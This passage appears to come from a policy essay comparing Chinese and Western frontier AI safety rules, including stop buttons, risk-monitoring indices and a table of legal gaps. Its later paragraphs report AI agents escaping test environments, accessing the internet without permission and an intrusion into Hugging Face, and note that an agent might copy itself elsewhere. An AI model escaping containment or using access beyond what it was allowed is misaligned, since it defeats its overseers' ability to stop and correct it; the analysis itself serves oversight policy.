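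Beijing has nevertheless rejected American calls to slow down. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) explains that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. That view gives officials good reason to apply familiar methods of risk control, but those methods will look inadequate to anyone who thinks a very capable system might resist control.

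Version 2.0 of the safety framework contains the most concrete proposals. It warns that terrorists could use AI to obtain knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposes excluding sensitive data in these fields from training, as Sheehan and Singer describe. It also suggests guarding against loss of control with circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. Emergency stop buttons in factories work because the machine cannot keep anyone from pressing them. A stop button for an AI agent would help only if somebody noticed the problem in time and the agent had not already copied itself elsewhere.

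China Daily reported that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that the framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a report from a forum that the CAC organises also warned of risks to human survival. About 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed to that report, so it is weaker evidence of what Chinese officials believe.

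Concordia AI measures these risks in actual models. In May 2026 it reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, since it had launched a new version of its monitoring platform in July.

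An earlier monitoring report, *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, found smaller rises over a year in the highest index recorded, of 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risk, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risk. GPT and Claude models stayed low in every field. The index is not a probability, so a 50% rise does not make a disaster 50% more likely. But regular measurements like these could partly replace the accident record that AI lacks, because they show a danger growing before anyone gets hurt.

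China's technical standards lag behind these warnings. The first national standards on AI security concentrated on current harms, and later guidelines on emergency response mentioned frontier risks only briefly, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* and *AI Safety in China #23*, respectively. Concordia AI found that a TC260 report on AI agents, which identified 11 threats, dealt mostly with near-term problems such as data leaks, although it also included ways for people to intervene. So the bodies that warn about extreme risks have not yet turned most of their warnings into tests that a company could fail.

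### Which gaps do Western laws share?

Western frontier AI laws start from catastrophic risk, but they share several of the same gaps.

| Gap | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| No accident record | Computing threshold applies without one; the company sets its own danger levels | Computing threshold applies without one; the company defines acceptable risk in advance |
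| Losses beyond any penalty | Shared: $1 million per violation | Shared, though fines grow with turnover |
| Models that are hard to inspect | Shared, and officials have no power to inspect | Shared, but officials can demand access to the model |
| Harm before release | Partly covered: summaries of risk from internal use | Partly covered: mainly for models headed for the market |
| Weights already published | Shared: duties apply at release, but nobody can recall copies | Shared: even the power to order a recall cannot reach every copy |
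| Blame that encourages silence | Weaker, since executives face no personal fine | Weaker, for the same reason |

California's rule on internal use may be weaker than it looks because it relies on the developer's own framework. One of Calvin's complaints, as relayed by Mowshowitz, is that Anthropic wrote a "frontier compliance framework" that is separate from its main safety policy, weaker than it, and has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

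Ordinary Chinese workplaces also have some useful practices that Western laws don't require. SB 53, for example, does not require anyone to look for faults continuously, record each one and name the person who will fix it. If OpenAI had recorded its agents' first escapes in May and given a named person a deadline to fix the faults, that might have mattered more than another published framework.

SB 53 also has no counterpart to the Chinese worker's right to stop work in an emergency. An engineer who saw agents accessing the internet without permission would have to persuade a manager to stop the run, and the agents would continue in the meantime. Adapting this right to AI development would take some care, since the engineer's life would rarely be in danger and a needless halt could waste an expensive experiment.

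No American frontier AI law provides for a public investigation into the cause of a serious incident. OpenAI itself chose METR to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion, whereas the Chinese government appoints the team that investigates a factory explosion. The team's report can take a long time, as it did after the Panjin explosion, but rival companies eventually learn what went wrong from someone other than the company responsible.

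Unlike the draft Chinese standard for water projects, SB 53 also does not require companies to reassess their risks after someone else's accident. OpenAI's announcement in July 2026 therefore did not oblige any other developer in California to check its own test environments. Anthropic did check, and disclosed its first three incidents nine days later.
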